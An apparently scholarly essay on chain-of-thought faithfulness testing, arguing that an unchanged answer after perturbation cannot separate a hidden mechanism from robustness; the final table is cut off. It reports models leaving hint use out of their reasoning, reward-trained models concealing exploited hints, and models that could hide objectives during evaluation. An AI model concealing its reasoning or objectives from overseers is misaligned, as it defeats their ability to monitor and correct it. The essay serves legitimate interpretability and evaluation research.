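# Why behavioural tests cannot tell a different mechanism from mere insensitivity to a perturbation

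## Faithfulness tests and the two explanations of an unchanged answer

Large language models tend to do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Many people treat these steps, called the chain of thought, as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that about 22% base their method or their safety argument on this record being accurate. To test its accuracy, researchers usually alter the written steps or the question and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may have reached its answer by a different mechanism from the one it wrote down, or it may just be insensitive to that particular alteration.

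In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers in writing. To add 204 + 443, for example, the model breaks up the second number and adds it in pieces: 204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644, 644 + 3 = 647. Suppose an experimenter alters the working so that the second step starts from 404 instead of 604, then lets the model continue. A model that works only from the latest number on the page should end at 447, but GPT-OSS-20B still answers 647. This result is typical, as only 11.7% of 3,072 continuations after an error of this kind ended in a wrong total.

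The model may have computed 647 from the two original numbers by some internal route, without using the written sums. In that case, the answer came from a different mechanism than the one on the page. Or the model may have used the written sums, detected that 404 does not follow from 204 + 400, and corrected the error. That would be surface robustness, where the model uses the stated reasoning but this particular edit doesn't change the answer. The output is 647 in both cases. Even a written "wait" in the continuation doesn't show which explanation is right, as Kang and colleagues point out, since a model that already had the right total could also write "wait" when it met a number that conflicted with it.

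### What the tests are meant to measure

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definition of faithfulness that most later work quotes: a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. An explanation can easily have one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that reads well but has nothing to do with how the program made the forecast. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

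The same paper also argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. It adds that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is always an approximation and loses some information, so if a single counterexample is enough to reject a method, every method will eventually be rejected.

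If reading a chain of thought can't show whether it is faithful, one has to experiment. A perturbation is a deliberate edit to the question or the chain of thought, made to see whether the output changes. A behavioural test, or black-box test, uses only inputs and outputs. A null result is one in which the perturbation doesn't change the answer.

Judging faithfulness from such results requires an extra premise. Jacovi and Goldberg state the one the field was already using implicitly: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. This premise does not help with the falsified sum, where the decision stayed the same and the experimenter wanted to know whether the reasoning did too. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that two mechanisms must get the same score on a test if they respond identically to every perturbation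 in it.

### Editing the chain of thought

Later work relies most on the tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic. Most experiments used one assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought, typically about four sentences long, then asked the model in a separate turn for the single most likely answer. They edited the chains in four ways.

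In the early answering test, researchers cut the chain of reasoning off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and ask for the answer each time. If the model already gives the same answer as it would after the full chain, they infer that the remaining reasoning was post hoc, meaning it was written after the conclusion was fixed. The chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

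The rival explanation is that the model uses its chain of thought when it has one but can answer without it when it is removed. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make roughly this criticism, arguing that all tests of this kind presuppose that the model needs its chain of thought. If it doesn't, an unchanged answer may show only that the model is answering from the question.

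Lanham and colleagues' results partly support this. The table's two middle columns give the area over the curve, a score that is 0 when every cut or corrupted chain leads to the original answer and rises as more answers change.

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without chain → with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
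| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 → 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 → 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

The tasks at the bottom are ones the model could do well without writing anything, so we would not expect cutting the chain to change many answers there. But how much the chain helps does not fully explain how often the answers change. On LogiQA the chain adds only one point of accuracy, yet the answers change more than on any task except AQuA. On HellaSwag the chain makes the model less accurate, yet the answers depend on the chain more than they do on the science questions.

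Adding mistakes is the test closest to the falsified sum. A second model rewrites one sentence of the chain to contain an error, and the model under test continues from it. An unchanged answer again counts as a sign of post hoc reasoning. In one example, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the people have at least four. When the 24% in the chain was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. The answer changed, which under this test means that the model was using the chain.

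In that example, the option nearest to 6% was the original 7.2%. Had the model picked it, the score would have counted the answer as unchanged even though the model had followed the error. The answer can also stay the same because the edit was weak, since Lanham and colleagues report a plausible mistake in only "at least 80%" of cases. Or the model may catch the error, as in the opening example. Kang and colleagues object to the measure on this ground: a model that corrects the mistake and a model that follows it are both using the written text, but only the one that follows it ends at a new answer. The score therefore counts every correction as evidence against the chain's faithfulness. Researchers can try to sort the continuations by reading them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used the labels silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation, but the line between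 the first two shifted with the instructions they gave to the model doing the sorting.

In the other two tests, a null result counts as evidence that the chain is faithful. In the paraphrasing test, a model that has not seen the question rewords the beginning of the chain, and the model under test continues from the new wording. This checks for useful information that a chain could encode in its punctuation or choice of words, where a human reader would not notice it. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost every task, so Lanham and colleagues infer that the phrasing is unlikely to contain such a code. That inference is reasonable for AQuA, where other tests show that the answer depends on the chain. It is much weaker for ARC Easy, because rewording a chain that had no influence on the answer would also leave accuracy unchanged.

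The filler-token test replaces the whole chain of thought with a string of dots. Every extra word a model writes gives it more computation before it answers, and a chain of thought might help for that reason alone, regardless of what the words mean. The dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, and accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Lanham and colleagues conclude that extra computation alone does not explain the benefit. They suggest that accuracy fell because long rows of dots are unlike anything in the model's training data. This also weakens their conclusion, since a model might be able to use the extra computation when it writes real words but not when it is given dots.

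In the study's most quoted result, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion one on seven of the eight tasks. On made-up addition problems, the larger models and the easier sums gave the most unchanged answers. Lanham and colleagues read this as larger models reasoning less faithfully. The results would look the same if larger models could reach the right answer with or without the chain, and used it when it was there. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate access to the model's real reasoning process, so they could not check their verdicts against it. The figures come from a model many generations old, but the test designs are still in use.

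### Editing the question

In a second group of tests, experimenters edit what comes before the chain of thought rather than the chain of thought itself. They look for an edit that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the edit.

Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding biasing features to prompts. A prompt for a multiple-choice task often includes a few solved examples. In one test they reordered the options in those examples so that the correct one always had the same letter, and in another they added a remark that the user thinks the answer is (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often gave the answer the bias favoured. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy dropped by as much as 36% when the bias pointed at wrong answers, and the explanations never mentioned the reordering. Instead, the models gave detailed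 reasons for the wrong option. This result is also old, and the models were replaced long ago.

The forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the design in causal terms. In the naive picture, the question causes the reasoning, and the reasoning causes the answer. If two prompts differ only in a bias, and the answers differ while neither prompt's reasoning mentions the bias, then the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer.

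It is less clear what the explanation leaves out. Parcalabescu and Frank note that a model may not recognise the biasing feature at all, in which case it can't be expected to report it. The bias may also have affected the answer through the reasoning. In their example, the question is what 3! equals, and the prompt suggests the wrong option, 3. The model writes "3! = 3" and picks that option. The suggestion distorted the calculation, which may well have produced the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, another forum post, takes this view of many such cases, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. If the bias doesn't change the model's answer, the test can't judge the explanation, because there is no influence to report.

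Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained a small model to find the edits automatically by inserting words into an input until the prediction changed. One of their tasks was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the premise described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit." The model under test answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When the word "blue" was inserted before "suit", it switched to "contradiction" and explained that a man is not a tall person. This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

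When the researchers combined their trained editor with random insertions, failure rates reached 37% of all test cases on that task, and 52% and 59% on two commonsense tasks. The models were versions of T5-base, which is very small by current standards.

Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge the rival explanation that an insertion may shift the model's focus to another part of the sentence, so that the new prediction does not rest on the inserted word. They guess that this is rare but do not test it. They also suggest that if the editor finds few revealing insertions, that could be evidence of faithfulness, but this null result is again ambiguous. The editor tried four candidates at each of four positions in each input. An answer that stayed the same through all sixteen insertions might have changed with another, and they note that a wider search could find more failures.

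In their second test, which runs in the opposite direction, they build a new input from the reasons in the explanation and check whether the model makes the same prediction. For one pair of sentences, the model had answered "neutral", explaining that people talking "does not mean they are having a chat". Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that one followed from the other. The stated reason was not sufficient for the prediction, so the explanation failed the test. Up to 40% of explanations failed this way on one of the common-sense tasks.

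In this test, an unchanged answer is a pass. A pass is weak evidence of faithfulness when there are only two or three labels, because the model could reach the same label from the rebuilt input for an unrelated reason. A failure is also ambiguous, because a bare pair of clauses is an unusual input and the model may handle it differently from full sentences. The method is hard to apply to new tasks. It relies on explanations that follow fixed templates, and the researchers could rebuild at most 4,487 of 10,000 inputs from the premise-and-hypothesis data.

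### Hints and reasoning models

From late 2024 the main AI companies began training "reasoning models" specifically to write long chains of thought. Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted Turpin's idea to these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each exam question with and without a hint at a particular answer, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reused the six categories in *Lie to Me* and gives examples: an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, a tag that looks like an answer key, and a leak from a hacked database. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the hint influenced it, and the experimenters then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

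Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Reasoning models still seem to do better than models without this training. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that they mention such cues significantly more often. Young's larger study of twelve open models found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. It put DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

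That last factor has a considerable effect. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young ran three automatic classifiers over the same 10,276 responses, and their overall rates spanned almost 13 percentage points. The rate also depends on which part of the output is checked. By a rough keyword count, the twelve models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces and in about 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. A single percentage for "the faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1" therefore reflects many of the researcher's choices as well as the model's behaviour.

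As in the earlier bias tests, when written reasoning omits a hint, the reasoning may have been a pretext, or it may have contributed to the answer but been incomplete. The null results are easy to overlook because the acknowledgement rate leaves them out. In Young's data, the answer switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of the 29,880 runs with a written hint, about a third. In most of the rest, the hint had no visible effect on the answer. The model may have passed over the hint entirely in some of these runs and weighed and rejected it in others, and the acknowledgement rate does not distinguish the two.

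A changed answer is also ambiguous, though less obviously. If the model in the addition example instead follows the falsified 404 and ends at 447, the written number clearly steered that run. That doesn't show that the written 604 steered the original run, where the model may have had 647 from the start and no written number conflicted with it. Kang and colleagues note that in their own experiments an edit can send the model down a path it would not otherwise have taken, and the test then measures the new path.

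## Why different mechanisms can give identical test results

Mohammad and colleagues' result about tied scores rests on a definition of what a behavioural test has to work with. The tester chooses a set I of perturbations to the question x, the chain of thought c, or both, applies each perturbation ι, notes what the model M outputs, and ends up with a list of pairs:

R(M, x, c) = { (ι, M(ι(x, c))) : ι ∈ I }

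Mohammad and colleagues call this list the intervention-response profile. A behavioural detector is any rule g that turns the profile into a score between 0 and 1, where a score above some threshold counts as "faithful". The early answering test and the mistake test both fit this definition, since for them g is little more than a count of the answers that changed. A large neural network trained on thousands of profiles would fit it too.

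The theorem compares a mechanism in which the chain of thought produces the answer with one in which the chain is epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without helping to cause it. Suppose both mechanisms have the same profile, p. The detector then gives both the same score, g(p), and therefore the same verdict. Using a better g or repeating the same edits more often doesn't help. The argument also holds if the model picks its answers partly at random, in which case the profile lists a probability for each answer instead of a single answer.

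The proof is short because the theorem assumes the hard part, that a faithful and an epiphenomenal mechanism can have identical profiles. The theorem also holds only for the chosen set of edits. Mohammad and colleagues note that a richer set might separate the two mechanisms, and so might measurements of the model's internal states, which have their own assumptions and failure modes. The main questions are therefore whether such pairs exist and whether more edits would always separate them.

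### Four adders

We can see why different mechanisms can give identical test results by comparing four imaginary adding machines. Each receives the sum from the opening example, 204 + 443, and the written three-step chain that reaches 647.

Adder A copies the last sum in the chain. Adder B adds the two numbers in the question without reading the chain. Adder C reads the chain, checks each step against the question, repairs any step that is wrong or missing, and reports the last sum. If the question is missing, it reports the last sum as written. Adder D does the same as Adder B, except that it reports the chain's last sum if the question is missing.

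The corrupted chain contains the same error as before, 404 in place of 604, and ends at 447.

| Adder | Chain intact | Chain corrupted | Question removed | Question removed, chain corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (copies the chain) | 647 | 447 | 647 | 447 |
| B (question only) | 647 | 647 | no answer | no answer |
| C (checks and repairs the chain) | 647 | 647 | 647 | 447 |
| D (question first, chain as a fallback) | 647 | 647 | 647 | 447 |

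Corrupting the chain separates A from the others. B, C and D all still answer 647, so they get the same score on the mistake test, although C worked from the chain. B and C are tied only because the tester has not yet tried the right edit. A bigger error in the chain would not separate them, but removing the question would, because B would have no numbers to add while C could still read the total from the chain.

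No input-output test can separate C from D. Both report the correct total whenever there is a question, whatever the chain contains, and the last number in the chain whenever there isn't. Those two cases cover every possible input. But when the question and the chain are both intact, C gets its answer from the chain and D doesn't, which is the difference a faithfulness test is supposed to detect.

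C does not need the total in advance to check the chain, so it is a different mechanism from D. It checks one small step at a time, such as 604 + 40, and never adds the two three-digit numbers directly. It reports the number it found or repaired on the page.

The tie depends on error-free arithmetic. If both machines made occasional mistakes, D would make them on the whole sum and C on single steps, and a tester could look for that difference in their wrong answers. Real models make mistakes, so perfect ties of this kind are an idealisation. The problem still arises in practice when a model rarely errs on the test questions, as on the easiest science questions in the Anthropic study, because there are then few wrong answers to compare.

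### How many perturbations a test needs

It would help to know in advance which extra edit will break ties like the one between B and C. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) work this out in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* for systems that take in numbers and report a number. Their example is a vision-language model, which accepts images or video along with text. The model is given a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and has to report the droplet's speed. To do this properly, it must determine how many pixels the droplet moved, read from the ruler how many millimetres a pixel represents, and use the frame rate stated in the prompt.

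Leave the frame rate aside for now, and call the movement in pixels m and the millimetres per pixel c. Khanbayov and colleagues write the reported value as a product of powers:

report = κ · m^θ₁ · c^θ₂

Here κ is a constant, and each exponent shows how strongly the report depends on its input. An exponent of 0 means the system ignores that input. Since the true distance is m × c, a system that measures properly has θ = (1, 1).

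A perturbation multiplies m by some factor a₁ and c by some factor a₂. The report then changes by a ratio r, and taking logarithms gives

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂

Each perturbation gives one equation of this kind. Khanbayov and colleagues stack them into log **r** = Uθ, where each row of the matrix U holds the logarithms of one perturbation's factors. Finding out which inputs the system uses then means solving these equations for θ. Two systems with exponents θ and θ′ give the same responses exactly when U(θ − θ′) = 0. For the tests to distinguish every pair of different systems with n inputs, U must have rank n, meaning that it contains n rows none of which is a linear combination of the others. This requires at least n perturbations.

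Suppose the experimenter relabels the ruler so that every marking stands for twice the length, and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The factors are (1, 2), and the equation reduces to θ₂ = log₂ r. This test shows whether the system uses the ruler, but it leaves θ₁ undetermined. A system that follows the droplet but ignores the ruler therefore gives the same result as one that reports a fixed number without using the video. Multiplying the label by 100 instead of 2 doesn't help, because it gives the same equation with both sides scaled up.

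Now suppose the experimenter doubles the width and height of the whole frame, including the droplet and ruler, but leaves the lengths printed on the ruler unchanged. The droplet moves twice as many pixels, but each pixel represents half as many millimetres. The factors are (2, ½), and the equation is θ₁ − θ₂ = log₂ r.

| System | θ | Ruler label doubled | Frame enlarged twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
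| Measures properly | (1, 1) | report × 2 | report × 1 |
| Follows the droplet, ignores the ruler | (1, 0) | report × 1 | report × 2 |
| Always gives the same number | (0, 0) | report × 1 | report × 1 |

Enlarging the frame also fails to separate some systems, because a proper measurement and a fixed number both stay the same. With both perturbations, though, each system in the table gives a different pair of responses. Adding the frame rate as a third input requires a third perturbation, in which the prompt states a different frame rate.

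The product of powers is a strong assumption, and Khanbayov and colleagues prove that their method requires it. The ratio r is the same from every starting point only if the system has this form. Suppose a system reports the true speed plus 1 m/s. When the true speed doubles from 1 to 2 m/s, the reported speed goes from 2 to 3 m/s, a ratio of 1.5. When the true speed doubles from 10 to 20 m/s, the ratio is about 1.9. An average of such ratios would depend on which clips were in the test. The formula also can't be applied directly to a multiple-choice question with a paragraph of reasoning, which has no factors to take logarithms of. The design rule does carry over. As with the adders, a stronger version of the same edit can't replace a different edit.

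### A score for a system that ignores the input

A system that doesn't use the ruler can still be right by luck, so a tester needs to know how high it could score. In one measure, Khanbayov and colleagues ask the model how many millimetres lie between two ruler marks and count the answer as correct if it is within 10% of what the ruler shows. A third of the items use the original label, a third use half that value and a third use double.

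A system that ignores the ruler gives answers that don't depend on the label. The three values are far enough apart that any number it gives can be within 10% of at most one of them, so it is right on at most a third of the items. Choosing numbers at random doesn't help, since an average of scores that are each at most 1/3 is also at most 1/3. Always reporting one of the three values reaches this bound. The argument requires that nothing else in the video or the prompt reveals which label is in use, but it doesn't need the product of powers. With only two of the labels, the bound would be 1/2.

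Khanbayov and colleagues tested three models on 27 high-speed clips of droplets, with three labels and three wordings of the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 0 of 243 right, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 1 of 240, and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B got 0 of 243. All three scored far below what a system could get without looking, because they kept giving round numbers. Gemini answered 1.0 mm on 236 items and Qwen3-VL on all 243, while Qwen2.5-VL mostly answered 0.5. The marks on the actual ruler were a sixteenth of an inch apart, or 1.5875 mm, and neither 0.5 nor 1.0 is within 10% of this spacing, its half or its double. The researchers themselves had at first taken it for a millimetre ruler. They noticed the mistake when the speeds they calculated differed by 40% on average from those expected under free fall.

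They then told each model to ignore the video and report the ruler's true spacing every time. All three complied on all 81 items and scored exactly 1/3, which was better than when they were trying to measure. A tester who saw only the 1/3 score could not know whether the model was ignoring the ruler or reading it correctly only on the unaltered items.

Khanbayov and colleagues conclude that none of the three models can be told apart from the same model instructed to ignore the video, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. The scores on the ruler question differed, and when the researchers resized the frame, Qwen3-VL's reported speeds changed in a way that they say rules out a constant answer. The narrower finding, that no model responded to the ruler as a measuring system should, is well supported for these clips, although they all come from a single recording session. Supplying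 the true spacing as text didn't produce the right responses either, so poor visual perception can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers applied all three kinds of perturbation only to Qwen2.5-VL, so it is the only model whose exponents the theorem could in principle determine. Its reported speed fell by about a fifth on average both when they halved the ruler's label and when they doubled it. Halving implies θ₂ = 0.33, while doubling implies θ₂ = −0.31. No single exponent fits both results, so the model doesn't belong to the family the theorem covers.

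Even when the theorem applies, a full set of perturbations shows which inputs a system uses and how strongly, but not how the system combines them. One system might convert pixels to millimetres and then multiply by the frame rate. Another might multiply the ruler's scale by the frame rate first, then by the pixels. Both have θ = (1, 1, 1), so no choice of factors will distinguish them. The exponents also don't show why a system ignores an input. Khanbayov and colleagues point out that a model trained to disregard the ruler and one that never learned to read it would both have a ruler exponent of 0.

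This is a serious limitation for a test of chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is usually meant to determine how the model reaches its answer. Showing that the answer depends on the question and can depend on the chain does not distinguish C from D.

### Subcircuits that match a network's outputs

A similar difficulty appears even in networks so small that researchers can list every candidate explanation. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They then looked for subcircuits, the parts left after removing some neurons and connections, that still gave the right output on their own. If there had been only one, it would have been a natural explanation of how the network computes XOR.

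Several subcircuits got all four possible inputs right, and many of these were not contained in one another. Choosing the smallest didn't single one out, because two had the same number of connections arranged differently. When the researchers added noise to the inputs, every subcircuit began to disagree with the full network, but the two best candidates remained close. One followed the network's raw output more closely on one of the inputs, while the other agreed with its final 0s and 1s more often. Stretching the inputs, for instance from (0, 1) to (0, 10), didn't separate the leading candidates either.

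The researchers repeated the experiment with a network trained with almost no noise. The candidates differed more, but their rankings conflicted, because one subcircuit was more robust to noise and another to stretched inputs. Under some noise, a subcircuit did better than the full network it was supposed to explain.

Unlike C and D, these subcircuits give different outputs on some inputs beyond the four basic ones. But those differences don't settle which subcircuit the network uses. Which candidate looks best depends on the inputs the experimenter happens to try, and matching the network's outputs is only indirect evidence about which part of the network produces them. Examining the network's internals doesn't automatically solve this, because several internal explanations can also fit the same network.

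### Mimicry in psychology

Psychologists encountered both kinds of tie decades earlier because, for most of their field's history, they too could record only inputs and outputs.

Psychologists disagreed about whether people search their memory one item at a time (serially) or all at once (in parallel). In 1966 Saul Sternberg found that the time people took to decide whether an item was in a memorised list increased linearly with the length of the list. Many psychologists came to treat this pattern as proof of serial search, in which every extra item adds the same amount of time. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that a parallel search with limited capacity can produce the same pattern, because the items share a fixed amount of processing and slow one another down. Sternberg had ruled out only parallel searches in which each item takes as long as it would alone.

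Serial and parallel search can take the same amount of time. Suppose a serial searcher needs 40 milliseconds for each item, so five items take 200. A parallel searcher that works on all five at once, each at a fifth of full speed, also takes 200. With ten items, both need 400. In Townsend's view, a line that rises with the number of items shows first of all that capacity is limited, while a flat line is much better evidence because it can strongly indicate parallel search. He complains that researchers had paid too little attention to this asymmetry. He also objects to calling the process serial by convention when the data can't decide, because people soon accept an unchallenged convention as fact.

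Different experiments could distinguish serial from parallel processing here. In one design, people look for a target in a display where every item is a target, so they can respond as soon as they have found one. Someone who searches serially needs to check only one item, however many there are. Someone who searches in parallel should generally respond faster as targets are added, because they can respond to whichever item they finish processing first. In another design, five items appear either together for 200 milliseconds or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. If processing is serial, each item gets only about 40 milliseconds when they appear together, so accuracy should drop. If processing is parallel, each item gets 200 milliseconds either way. Townsend reports that results from both designs mostly favoured parallel processing.

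These experiments also rely on assumptions, the first that people stop when they find a target, and the second that presenting the items in sequence does not disturb serial processing. Some models still cannot be told apart, so Townsend recommends combining several methods. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, add that researchers have often confused the question of whether processing is serial or parallel with three others: when the search stops, whether the items affect one another, and how much capacity there is.

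Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural tests could not settle a dispute about how people store mental images. Some psychologists held that people store them in a picture-like form, and others that people store them as propositions, abstract statements about what is where. Anderson showed that a theory of either kind can predict the same behaviour as a theory of the other, provided that its processes are free to vary.

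His proof treats a model as three steps. An encoding e turns what the person sees into an internal representation, a transformation t changes that representation, and a decoding d turns the result into a response. Now take a translation f that converts every representation of the first model into one of the second, with no two sharing a translation, so that a reverse translation f⁻¹ exists. Build the second model as follows, applying the operations from right to left:

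e* = f e,  t* = f t f⁻¹,  d* = d f⁻¹

The second model's three steps, run in order, give d f⁻¹ f t f⁻¹ f e. Each f⁻¹ f cancels out, leaving d t e, which is the first model. The two models therefore always give the same response. The second can also reproduce the first's reaction times, as long as each of its steps can take the same time as the corresponding step in the first.

In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture model, the mind rotates a grid of filled and empty squares in small steps until the letter is upright. In the propositional model, the letter is a list of statements about line segments, lengths and angles, and the mind changes the number for the letter's orientation in small steps. Anderson considered slowly changing a number no more arbitrary than slowly turning a picture. He thought considerations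 such as simplicity might narrow the choice, but that no one could establish whether the representation is pictorial or propositional without decisive physiological data.

Anderson's critics replied quickly. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) accepted Anderson's theorem but denied that it supported his conclusions. One of the fallacies he listed was the assumption that a reversible translation links the corresponding states of rival theories. Anderson's construction doesn't work without such a translation. Hayes-Roth also argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that picture-like models seem to differ from propositional ones in this way.

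Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, argues that matching behaviour is not enough to make two theories equivalent. He calls two theories weakly equivalent if they describe different mechanisms with the same input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent only if they also match more closely in how the behaviour comes about. Suppose two theories predict the same response times, but one calculates them from an equation while in the other they follow from the number of operations performed. He argues that psychologists would prefer the second because they read response time as a sign of how much computation took place. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* states that evidence favouring one of two behaviourally equivalent programs has to be indirect evidence about the states between input and output.

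The adders C and D are weakly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense, but clearly not strongly equivalent. Anderson was willing to say that the difference between two models becomes almost meaningless when they go through corresponding operations. That is defensible for two ways of writing down the same rotation, but C and D don't go through corresponding operations, since one takes its answer from the chain and the other doesn't read it. Response times are also less useful with language models than with people, because most models put every word or piece of a word through the same number of processing layers, however hard the question is.

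### Claims that something is absent

A tester who concludes that a model has no hidden second route to its answer is claiming an absence, which is especially hard to support from behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make this argument about AI regulation, which increasingly calls for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective throughout an evaluation produces the same record as a model that never had one. They think behavioural tests can be enough to show that a capability is present or to put limits on bias, but not to show that deception is absent. Aviation and medicine can rely on testing and estimates of risk instead of proof, they argue, because engineers in those fields know the likely failures comparatively well and physics or chemistry limits what can happen. Their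 argument assumes that the model conceals its objective in every test anyone runs. A tester who found one situation that revealed the objective could tell the two models apart, as removing the question does for B and C. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the matter is partly empirical, and would substantially revise their position if evaluators began to catch hidden objectives routinely before release without looking inside the models.

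## Why an answer can survive a corrupted chain of thought

The adders show only some of the ways a null result can arise. Jia and Mu explain their method with a simpler sum. Someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the chain of thought contains 5 + 3 = 8. An experimenter changes this to 5 + 7 = 12 and lets the model continue, but it still answers 8. The table lists six possible causes of a null result like this.

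| Cause | What happened | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel computation | The model added 5 and 3 from the question and didn't use the written sum | Different mechanism |
| Open self-correction | The model wrote that the question says 3, not 7, and redid the sum | Surface robustness |
| Silent repair | The model checked the written sum, fixed it and didn't mention the error | Surface robustness |
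| Support from other steps | The model took the 8 from another line of the chain | Surface robustness |
| Weak perturbation | The model used the chain, but the edit changed something irrelevant to the total, such as the price of the apples | Surface robustness |
| High initial confidence | The edit made 8 less likely, but 8 was still the most likely answer | Surface robustness |

The most disputed explanation is silent repair, in which the model corrects the error without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues treat this as evidence of unfaithfulness, because the computation behind the final answer went beyond the written steps. This is a fair criticism of the text written after the error, but it isn't evidence against the original chain, because that chain had no error to repair.

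Support from other steps is a form of overdetermination, where two or more causes are present and each is enough to produce the answer alone. If the chain states the total twice and the experimenter changes only one copy, the model can use the other. The edited line was unnecessary, but the answer may still have depended on the chain as a whole. A model is harder to classify if it adds the numbers internally and also reads the written total, when either would have been enough, because the written explanation is then partly right.

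High initial confidence can hide an edit's influence from a test that records only the model's preferred answer. Suppose a model is choosing between two options and gives its original answer probability p. Its log-odds are m = log(p / (1 − p)), and the preferred answer flips only if an edit pushes m below 0. Suppose an edit lowers m by 3. If m was 5, p falls from 99.3% to 88.1% and the answer stays the same. If m was 1, p falls from 73.1% to 11.9% and the answer flips. The edit shifts the log-odds equally in both cases, but the test detects an effect only in the second.

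### Continuing from a corrupted step

Jia and Mu tried to sort null results at scale. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, and kept only questions it had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. In GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, they changed a number or an operation. In the MMLU exam questions and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. This produced 21,238 labelled continuations.

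They used three labels. In silent bypass, the model reaches the original answer without acknowledging or following the error ("So she has 8 apples total"). In self-correction, it detects the error and repairs it ("Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7"). In error propagation, it follows the error to a wrong answer ("She now has 12 apples"). For Gemma, the overall shares were 45.3%, 26.9% and 27.8%, but they varied greatly between benchmarks. Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with two other models.

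| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before the edit (%) | Error propagation (%) | Self-correction (%) | Silent bypass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 94.5 |
| | MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 36.3 | 41.5 |
| | BBH | 57.9 | 40.9 | 21.7 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 12.4 | 7.8 | 79.7 |
| | MMLU | 40.8 | 62.8 | 29.8 | 7.5 |
| | BBH | 40.1 | 65.5 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 38.5 | 5.1 | 10.9 | 83.9 |
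| | MMLU | 52.4 | 2.7 | 46.0 | 51.3 |
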